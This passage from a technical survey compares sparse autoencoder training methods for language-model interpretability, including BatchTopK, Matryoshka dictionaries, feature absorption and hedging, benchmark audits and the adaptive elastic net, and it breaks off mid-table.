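*Priors in Time* (2025) explains that limiting the number of active latents has the same effect as an L0 penalty with a suitable λ. This λ differs from input to input under TopK but is the same for the whole batch under BatchTopK. In the example, an L0 penalty keeps a latent if its squared score exceeds λ. Reproducing TopK's choices requires a λ between 16 and 25 for token A and between 0.09 and 0.25 for token B, while any λ between 1 and 4 reproduces BatchTopK's choices for both. BatchTopK is therefore close to the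 intended L0 penalty, except that the researcher chooses the average L0 and the data determine λ.

During training, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This would be unsuitable for analyzing a single sentence, so Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest score that survives in each of many batches and average these scores to get a threshold θ. After training, a latent is active whenever its score exceeds θ, which makes the finished autoencoder a JumpReLU autoencoder whose latents all have the same threshold.

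BatchTopK was compared with TopK and JumpReLU using autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B for a billion tokens each. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models and did less damage to the models' predictions. On GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, it also beat JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it damaged the model's predictions less only at an L0 of 16.

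The number of active latents in these autoencoders varied widely between tokens, from one to more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the special token at the start of each text. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were interpretable, but they expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the architectures are so similar.

The threshold gives the intended L0 only on data similar to the data used to set it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two identically configured BatchTopK autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, each with 64,000 latents. One was trained on randomly chosen data and the other on data selected by a different rule. In the evaluation, the first averaged 85.6 active latents and the second 63.4, probably because the second autoencoder's threshold suited its unusual training data and was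 too high for ordinary text.

### Quotas for latents

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) independently introduced the BatchTopK method, under the name Mutual Choice, along with a second method called Feature Choice. The scores for a batch can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest entries in each row, while Mutual Choice keeps the highest entries anywhere in the table. Feature Choice keeps a fixed number in each column, so each latent is active on the tokens where its score is highest.

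Equal quotas work badly because some features are far more common than others. In OpenAI's released autoencoders, the frequencies of latents roughly followed Zipf's law, the same relation between frequency and rank found in English words. Ayonrinde therefore gives the latent of rank i a quota proportional to 1/(i + β), with β around 6.8 for GPT-2 small. The most common latent is then active about 14 times as often as the one ranked 100th. These quotas recovered over ten percentage points more of the model's loss than equal quotas did.

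Training begins with Mutual Choice and can finish with a period of Feature Choice. During the first stage, an extra loss with the same form as AuxK trains "dying" latents on the remaining error before they stop activating. A latent counts as dying if it is in the least active quarter of the dictionary and activates less than 60% as often as Zipf's law predicts for its rank. On GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both recovered more of the model's loss than TopK at the same L0.

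Ayonrinde reports no dead latents with Feature Choice, even for dictionaries of 16 and 34 million latents. This is due more to the quotas than to what the latents have learned, since a latent with a quota is active on its best tokens even if it matches none of them well. With 16 million latents and an average L0 of 32, a batch also needs about half a million tokens to provide just one activation per latent. Ayonrinde's basic batch size was 1,536, and the paper describes a setup with dictionaries of up to 24,576 latents. Its comparison also lists a standard L1 autoencoder with 16 million latents as more than 90% dead, but that figure appears to be OpenAI's for a much smaller TopK autoencoder trained without countermeasures against dead latents.

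Another weakness of all three rules is that they treat a latent with a higher score as more important, even though one latent may naturally range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 20. A shared cut-off could then remove the first latent on inputs where it matters. Ayonrinde notes that JumpReLU avoids comparing latents by giving each one its own threshold.

### What large training runs use

The large open suites of 2025 and 2026 have all dropped the L1 penalty, but they replace it with different methods. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's second suite, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with JumpReLU autoencoders. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba, uses TopK and covers every layer of seven Qwen models. A month later, He and colleagues, also at Alibaba, chose JumpReLU for their own Qwen3 autoencoders.

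| Suite | Largest language model | Rule | Intended L0 | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU with a target L0 | 10 to 150 | 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 35 billion parameters | TopK | 50 or 100 | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| He and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | JumpReLU with a target L0 | 80 or 160 | 16,000 or 65,000 |

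In all three, the researchers choose L0 directly. The two JumpReLU suites still have a coefficient λ, but it only determines how strongly training pulls the number of active latents towards the target, so He and colleagues could leave it at 1 for every autoencoder. This removes much of the original reason for preferring TopK to a penalty.

Later work also still uses measures against dead latents. *Qwen-Scope* uses OpenAI's auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32, and almost all of its autoencoders finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. McDougall and colleagues start the encoder as the decoder's transpose and raise λ from zero over the first 50,000 steps. They also add a frequency penalty like the one described earlier, and a strong version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also used a Matryoshka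 loss, which requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The JumpReLU setup that Anthropic published in 2025 has no target L0, so its users still have to choose λ.

Smaller research projects more often use BatchTopK. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners prefer BatchTopK because it is much easier to train than JumpReLU. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the guide to the SAELens library, calls JumpReLU potentially better but trickier. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder it trains, including a new design that tracks how long features last across a text.

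These projects may not need as much data as the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in tests on Qwen3-8B, training BatchTopK autoencoders on a hundred times as much data raised the share of the model's loss recovered only from 98.4% to 98.9%, at nearly the same L0. However, high scores are easy to reach on this measure, and the extra data might still have changed which features the autoencoder learned.

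## Did better reconstruction give better features? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders all reconstruct activations better than L1 autoencoders with the same L0. Researchers mostly judged the new methods by this comparison, although an infinitely wide dictionary could score well on it without explaining anything. From 2024, several groups tested the features themselves. They found faults that the new methods share with L1 autoencoders, and another fault that a strong L1 penalty can sometimes prevent.

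### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, because the correct label is known for every word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and collected the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations, then searched each Gemma Scope autoencoder for the latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe.

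No autoencoder's latents did as well as the probes. At a low L0, the latents fired mostly on the right words but missed many of them, while at a high L0 they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words.

In one autoencoder, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", where a second latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The second latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the first latent normally would.

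Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of that latent's direction that lies along the S probe, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the latent for one word carries the letter information and the general latent fails to activate on that word.

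Ordinary feature splitting does less harm than absorption. One autoencoder had a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher who finds both can combine them. Absorption makes a latent fail to fire on certain words, and nobody would guess which ones from the words on which it does fire. A latent that seemed to track deception could miss cases in the same way, which matters if someone wants to use it as an alarm.

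Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is by counting words for which the probe classified the letter correctly, all the latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent clearly carried the letter information. They found such cases in every autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed feature, and the method doesn't work beyond layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token.

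### L1 and L0 both reward absorption

*A is for Absorption* includes a proof that absorption lowers the L1 penalty without worsening reconstruction. For example, two features, "starts with S" and "short", might be at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and "short" might never occur without "starts with S". The autoencoder can add δ times the S direction to the "short" latent's direction and lower the S latent's activation by δ whenever "short" is present. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and nothing changes for other words that start with S.

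The proof lets the "short" direction grow longer as it absorbs more. If every direction keeps length 1, as in the standard setup, the codes for the word "short" are:

| δ | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier (1,1) example, so gradient descent on an L1 penalty leads steadily towards full absorption. An L0 penalty is also lower with full absorption than with none. TopK has no penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error.

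The measurements are consistent with this. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope's autoencoders, which were trained with an L0 penalty, and in L1 and TopK autoencoders that they trained themselves on smaller models. Replacing L1 with a better count of active latents is therefore unlikely to eliminate absorption.

The two features don't have to match the proof's assumptions exactly. In a toy model with four features, an L1 autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature became a special case of another, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the specific one. When the general feature also varied in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and didn't fire when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Even when the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, the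 general feature's latent fell to 0.67 on inputs with both.

### Feature hedging

An autoencoder can also mix features because it has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes this to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

They study an autoencoder with a single latent, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. In one of their cases, feature A occurs alone in 30% of inputs, A and B occur together in 10%, and B never occurs alone. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If the latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B completely, so the average squared error is 0.10.

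Tilting the direction to (0.96, 0.29), so that it includes some of B, lowers the average error to 0.07. The error on inputs with A alone rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on inputs with both falls from 1 to 0.45. Squared error gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones, so training produces a latent that is slightly wrong everywhere.

A sparsity penalty does little here, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. The penalty can help when B sometimes occurs without A, since a tilted latent would then fire on extra inputs. In that case, an autoencoder with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 mixed the two features, and one with a coefficient of 0.1 learned A correctly. If B is less likely when A is present, the latent takes on a negative amount of B, and a larger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this.

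Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by training an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents to a copy, and training both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had been compensating for a missing feature, a new latent should learn that feature, and the old latent's direction should change. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it occurred at every width up to 65,536.

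BatchTopK autoencoders seemed to hedge more than L1 autoencoders, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features. If so, dropping the penalty made hedging slightly worse.

Width offers no escape from both problems. A wider dictionary hedges less and absorbs more.

### The wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Setting L0 too low has much the same effect as using too few latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. BatchTopK autoencoders trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

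They also built an autoencoder directly from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder, whose features were mixed. Judged by reconstruction and sparsity, the correct dictionary would therefore look much worse than the mixed one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, because some small step towards mixing always lowers the error. The mixing is therefore not just a result of training getting stuck. In a smaller toy model with a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct features with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents drifted away from those features.

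Whether L0 falls or rises during training also matters. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This is another reason to start dense and raise the sparsity penalty gradually, which Anthropic originally did to keep latents alive.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes checking an SAE's L0 using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of its dictionary directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be high when L0 is wrong. In the toy model, it was lowest at an L0 of 11.

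On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the number rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200, but many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, which was enough to rule out a very low L0 but not to identify the best one. The first-letter test suggests a lower L0, since the cleanest letter latents in Gemma Scope came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. There may be no single right value. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which would happen if latents need different thresholds. JumpReLU, unlike BatchTopK, allows each latent its own threshold, and JumpReLU autoencoders did better in the same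 tests when L0 was high.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main answer to absorption came from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls, because it trains several dictionaries inside one another. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2.$$

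Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. In the main experiment, M contains the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The objective also includes an auxiliary loss for dead latents, as in TopK.

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation for "short" without the "short" latent, so the S latent has to fire. If it didn't, the larger dictionaries could compensate with the "short" latent, but the smallest could not. When both latents first appear in the same dictionary, the loss doesn't prevent the S latent from failing to fire.

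In a small language model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, a separate latent had absorbed Lily, so the latent for female words no longer fired on the name. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a latent for Lily, but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

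On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka autoencoders with ordinary BatchTopK ones trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka has a slightly worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than BatchTopK, and it took about 50% longer to train. But it nearly removed a fault that made first-letter latents unreliable, and at higher values of L0 its reconstructions damaged the language model's predictions about as little as BatchTopK's did.

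Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. The innermost dictionary has only 2,048 latents, which is within the range where *Feature Hedging* found the most mixing. Giving the nested errors different weights improves the balance, but both faults remain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method also does not make separate training runs learn the same features.

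### Comparing the architectures

SAEBench tested whether the frontier predicts anything else. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven kinds of autoencoder with up to 65,000 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, and scored them on eight measures. Besides loss recovered, absorption and automated interpretability, these include:

- Sparse probing, which trains a classifier for a concept, such as a text's sentiment, using only the one or few latents that track it best.
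- Spurious correlation removal, which starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. The test removes the latents for the cue and checks how much the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- RAVEL, which edits latents to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that the model still gives French as the language of Paris.

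The architectures ranked differently on different measures. For an L0 below 100, BatchTopK was best on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures. P-annealing did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

L1 autoencoders came last on loss recovered and also on absorption, spurious correlation removal, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. The remedies for L1 therefore seem to have improved more than just reconstruction. But L1 autoencoders matched the others at removing selected knowledge from the model, and those with an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all for classifying with a single latent.

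Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and higher interpretability scores. Absorption got worse with size for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Removing a misleading cue also became less effective for most methods, even when Karvonen and colleagues accounted for the larger number of latents. Matryoshka generally improved on this test, but showed no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

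Some of these scores are less trustworthy than they appeared in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin also helped build SAEBench and worked on the studies of absorption, hedging and L0, so much of the criticism in this area comes from overlapping teams.

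One check repeated each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Scores varied by about 0.2% of their average on the newer sparse probing test and by 23% on targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed.

Another check tracked autoencoders' scores during training, when a sensible score should generally rise. Scores for both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. For two of the four autoencoders, the spurious correlation removal score fell even when the test removed ten latents, its standard setting.

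Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and compared each benchmark score with how well the dictionary matched those features. Sparse probing scores rose with the match, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionary should cover. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents removed, the correlation was about zero. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.

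Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka led are therefore poor evidence. Its leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still count, although the audit did not cover the absorption measure.

The audit also helps to explain why researchers still rely so much on the frontier. Reconstruction error can be measured precisely, even if it is not what they most want to know. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

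### Against simple baselines

Comparing autoencoders with one another doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. In 2025, three groups compared them with simpler methods, and Chanin summarises the results:

- Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers based on a few latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They tested conditions that might have favoured the latents, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data.
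- Wu and colleagues, in a benchmark called AxBench, found that steering a model with latents worked less well than asking for the behaviour in the prompt. It also worked less well than adding the difference between the average activations with and without a concept.
- Google DeepMind found similar weaknesses on a safety-related classification task and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

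DeepMind continued to work on sparse autoencoders and published the Gemma Scope 2 suite later that year. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

The faults described above may explain part of the gap. If a latent mixes correlated features, steering with it pushes the language model towards all of them at once, which could produce a combination that never occurred in its training. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a token that would have to represent a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixing explains the disappointing results in AxBench, but they did not test this by repeating the benchmark with a higher L0.

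Chanin reports that a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. If so, good scores on these tests don't show that training found the model's own features. The earlier finding that autoencoders score about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones also suggests this.

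Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons are based on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can only find what someone already thought to look for. In their 2026 position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. The base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues came across are an example of such a discovery.

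This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up one of the original hopes, that latents could be used as dependable detectors. It also doesn't resolve the problem raised by the result with random features, because a discovery method still has to separate real structure from patterns that any dictionary would produce.

### Do dictionaries converge on the same features?

If language models are built from a definite set of features, different autoencoders should find many of the same ones. In an early test, Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained identically except for the random seed shared only about 30% of their features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether autoencoders find a complete list of basic features. They trained further autoencoders on the dictionary directions and found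 that many latents were combinations of simpler parts. In a similar earlier experiment, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such results are compatible with a fixed set of features. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of these "atomic" features. If so, a dictionary too small to hold them all should still recover the most common ones, and a larger dictionary should recover those and more.

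Combining two features into one is less efficient than it seems. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could use a single word for the pair. But to describe a tree alone, they would need that word plus another to cancel the sidewalk, instead of just one word. Separate features are more efficient as long as each often occurs without the other.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They counted directions from two dictionaries as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary. Random directions in 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions almost never have a cosine that high, so chance can't explain the result.

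Directions also matched between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, at rates of 26% to 59%. The rate for principal component analysis was usually about 1% and at most 15%. Similar data alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap.

Their third prediction, about absorption and splitting, is that general features that had disappeared should return beside the specific ones once the dictionary is large enough. The latent that best detected words beginning with "a" did get worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for these meanings.

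As the dictionaries grew, k also rose, from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip in detecting "a" words disappeared. They conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. Here the defenders agree with *Sparse but Wrong*, which also attributes bad features to too low an L0.

The proof that absorption doesn't worsen reconstruction assumes that both features always have strength 1, so the general latent can fall exactly to zero. Peng and colleagues instead allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one. Full absorption would then require the general latent to go below zero on some inputs, which a ReLU prevents, so reconstruction would suffer. Absorption can still occur, since the toy autoencoder with varying strengths absorbed part of the general feature.

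The theory also guarantees the recovery of far fewer features than the experiments found. The guarantee covers a feature only if its frequency is more than some constant times the combined frequency of all the features beyond the dictionary's capacity. If the frequency of the feature ranked i falls as 1/i², and we ignore the constant, this covers about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096, while the experiments found about 2,900 persistent ones. The results are encouraging for larger dictionaries, but the proof does not yet explain them, and embeddings of whole texts may behave differently from the activations inside a chatbot.

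### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers at Goodfire, which had earlier trained L1 autoencoders on Llama 3, now argue that a learned dictionary may be unnecessary. Cammarata reinterprets the evidence that neurons are too hard to interpret in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the vision model Inception v1 was easy to interpret. After Cammarata added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

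On this view, many neurons look polysemantic because they gain new inputs by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated, as they really would be under superposition.

Cammarata estimates that, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

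In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined a larger Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so the neurons are already fairly sparse without any penalty. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons cause them and which use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

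AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Predicting a neuron's value token by token is harder. For strong activations, when Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's values with such predictions, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

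These findings seem to contradict the median score of 0 out of 14 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons in 2023. But they studied a tiny model and scored neurons across their whole range of activity. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's values, where they find most of its influence on the model.

Neurons have a clear advantage over latents because they are part of the model, so researchers don't have to choose an L0 or a dictionary size, and there is no reconstruction error. But the neurons in these studies are the hidden units of MLP layers, while most of the autoencoders compared above take the residual stream as input. Cunningham and colleagues found that, in the early layers, single entries of the residual stream were much harder to interpret than latents. Interpretable neurons would explain how each MLP layer contributes to the stream,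 but a researcher who wants to know what the combined vector represents would still need a way to decompose it.

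## Is the L1 penalty's non-smoothness to blame? Theory and new soft penalties, 2025 and 2026

Researchers often list non-smoothness among the L1 penalty's faults, but the complaint can mean four different things:

- The absolute value has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative.
- A latent with a negative score receives no gradient.
- The penalty pulls every active latent down with the same strength, however large the latent is.
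- The best code for an activation can change a lot when the activation changes a little.

### The corner at zero

In a ReLU sparse autoencoder, the L1 penalty adds no corner, meaning a point where the slope changes abruptly. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the sum of their absolute values is just their sum, which is smooth. The only corner is in the ReLU, where its input is zero, and it would still be there without the penalty (λ = 0). Ordinary ReLU networks have the same corner and train well.

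Smoothing the L1 penalty's corner at zero wouldn't remove shrinkage either, and it would lose the exact zeros. Suppose one latent f, which may be positive or negative, is fitted to a target with λ = 1, and the smooth penalty √(f² + 0.01) replaces |f|. A target of 3 gives 2.50, as it does under L1. A target of 0.3 gives 0.056, where L1 gives exactly zero.

Inactive features get no gradient because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs, whatever the penalty. TopK has the same problem without any penalty. L1 does cause shrinkage, but because its constant slope pulls active features toward zero, not because of its non-smooth point at zero.

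TopK and JumpReLU are less smooth than a ReLU with an L1 penalty, because their outputs jump. They need some help with training, such as stand-in gradients for JumpReLU's thresholds, but they reconstruct activations better than L1 autoencoders. If a lack of smoothness were the main problem, they should do worse. Proximal steps and spred solve the difficulty that the L1 penalty's corner at zero causes when an optimiser adjusts the coefficients directly, without a ReLU to set them to zero.

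The corner is therefore a poor explanation for the failures of L1 autoencoders. The sensitivity of the best code is a more plausible explanation, and according to a theory published in May 2026, it causes dead latents.

### Coherence and sensitive codes

Chaudhry and colleagues start from the Lasso solution, which the encoder has to approximate in one pass. This is harder when the active directions are nearly parallel, because small changes in the activation then cause large changes in the solution.

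In this example, two latents have the directions (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. With a very small λ, the best code for the activation (1.99, 0) sets both latents to 1. The table shows what happens when the second entry of the activation changes. For comparison, the last column gives the best code with only one active latent.

| Activation | Best code under a small L1 penalty | Best code with one latent |
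|---|---|---|
| (1.99, −0.2) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| (1.99, −0.01) | 0.95 and 1.05 | 0 and 1.98 |
| (1.99, 0.01) | 1.05 and 0.95 | 1.98 and 0 |
| (1.99, 0.2) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

While both latents are active, the L1 code can change 7 times as fast as the activation. For two active latents whose directions have cosine c, the maximum rate is 1/√(1 − c), which is 1.4 at a cosine of 0.5 and 100 at a cosine of 0.9999. With more active latents, the maximum rate depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix of active directions, which can be close to zero even if no two directions are nearly parallel.

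The L1 solution changes continuously at any activation x whose best code is unique, so Chaudhry and colleagues go too far in calling it "discontinuous". The loss is continuous and the penalty keeps the best codes bounded, so as nearby activations approach x, their best codes must approach the best code for x. In the table, the L1 code changes quickly but never jumps, while the one-latent code jumps as the second entry passes zero. On this measure, a hard limit on the number of latents is less stable than L1.

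More than one code can be optimal. If two latents have identical directions, every way of dividing a fixed total between them gives the same loss, so a solver could jump from one division to another. All the optimal codes still give the same reconstruction, which never changes by more than the activation does. The sensitivity is therefore in how the reconstruction is divided among the latents, which matters to anyone interpreting them.

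An encoder with moderate weights can't follow a very steep solution. In the last step of their argument, Chaudhry and colleagues say that training therefore pushes the unstable latents' scores below zero, after which the ReLU keeps them dead. They do not prove this step. Training could also produce an encoder that is inaccurate but stable, such as one that always uses one of two similar latents.

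### The adaptive elastic net

Their remedy borrows from two methods in statistics. The elastic net adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the Lasso, and the adaptive Lasso gives each coefficient its own L1 weight. After doubling to remove the factor of one half, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i w_i f_i(x) + \alpha\sum_i f_i(x)^2.$$

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the best code under this loss changes at most 1/(2√α) times as fast as the activation. With α = 0.01, the limit is 5, regardless of the coherence. The squared term causes further shrinkage, because a latent matching a target x by itself now takes the value (x − λw/2)/(1 + α).

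The weights depend on a running average āᵢ of each latent's value over all inputs, including those where it is zero:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar a_{\text{ref}}}{\bar a_i}\right)^{\gamma},\quad \text{limited to the range from 0.01 to 10.}$$

The reference value is the mean of these averages over the top 5% of latents, and γ is 0.5 in the largest experiment. If the reference is 0.1, a latent with an average of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with an average of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps and then move gradually to these values, which gives latents time to become useful.

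When discussing their results, Chaudhry and colleagues say that more latents survive because frequently active ones receive larger penalties, which leaves room for neglected ones. But their formula gives frequently active latents smaller penalties, and so does the version of the weights in their proofs. Unless the code differs from the formula, this explanation is wrong.

The formula also doesn't remove much of the L1 penalty. At least 95% of latents have an average no higher than the reference value, so their weights are at least 1 and they face a penalty no weaker than plain L1 with the same λ. Another problem is that the running average mixes how strongly a latent fires with how often it fires. A latent with a value of 10 on one token in 10,000 has an average of 0.001. In the example above, it gets ten times the weight of a latent with a value of 1 on one token in ten, whereas the adaptive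 Lasso would penalise the stronger latent less.

Under another theorem, an idealised version of the method finds the right set of latents and removes the L1 shrinkage, provided that the weighted penalty goes to zero for real features and grows without limit for spurious ones. But once the penalty on real features is gone, only the squared term limits them, and it doesn't produce zeros. The theorem therefore covers which latents belong in the dictionary, but not which should be active on a particular token.

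### Fewer dead latents, worse reconstructions

Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with TopK on artificial data, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The artificial data used 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. All the directions shared a common component, so a typical pair had a cosine of about 0.9. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents for Pythia and 131,072 for Llama. Each cell gives the result for TopK, then for the adaptive elastic net.

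| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, high coherence | 16 | 97.7%, 40.9% | 0.47, 0.51 |
| | 32 | 96.5%, 41.0% | 0.55, 0.67 |
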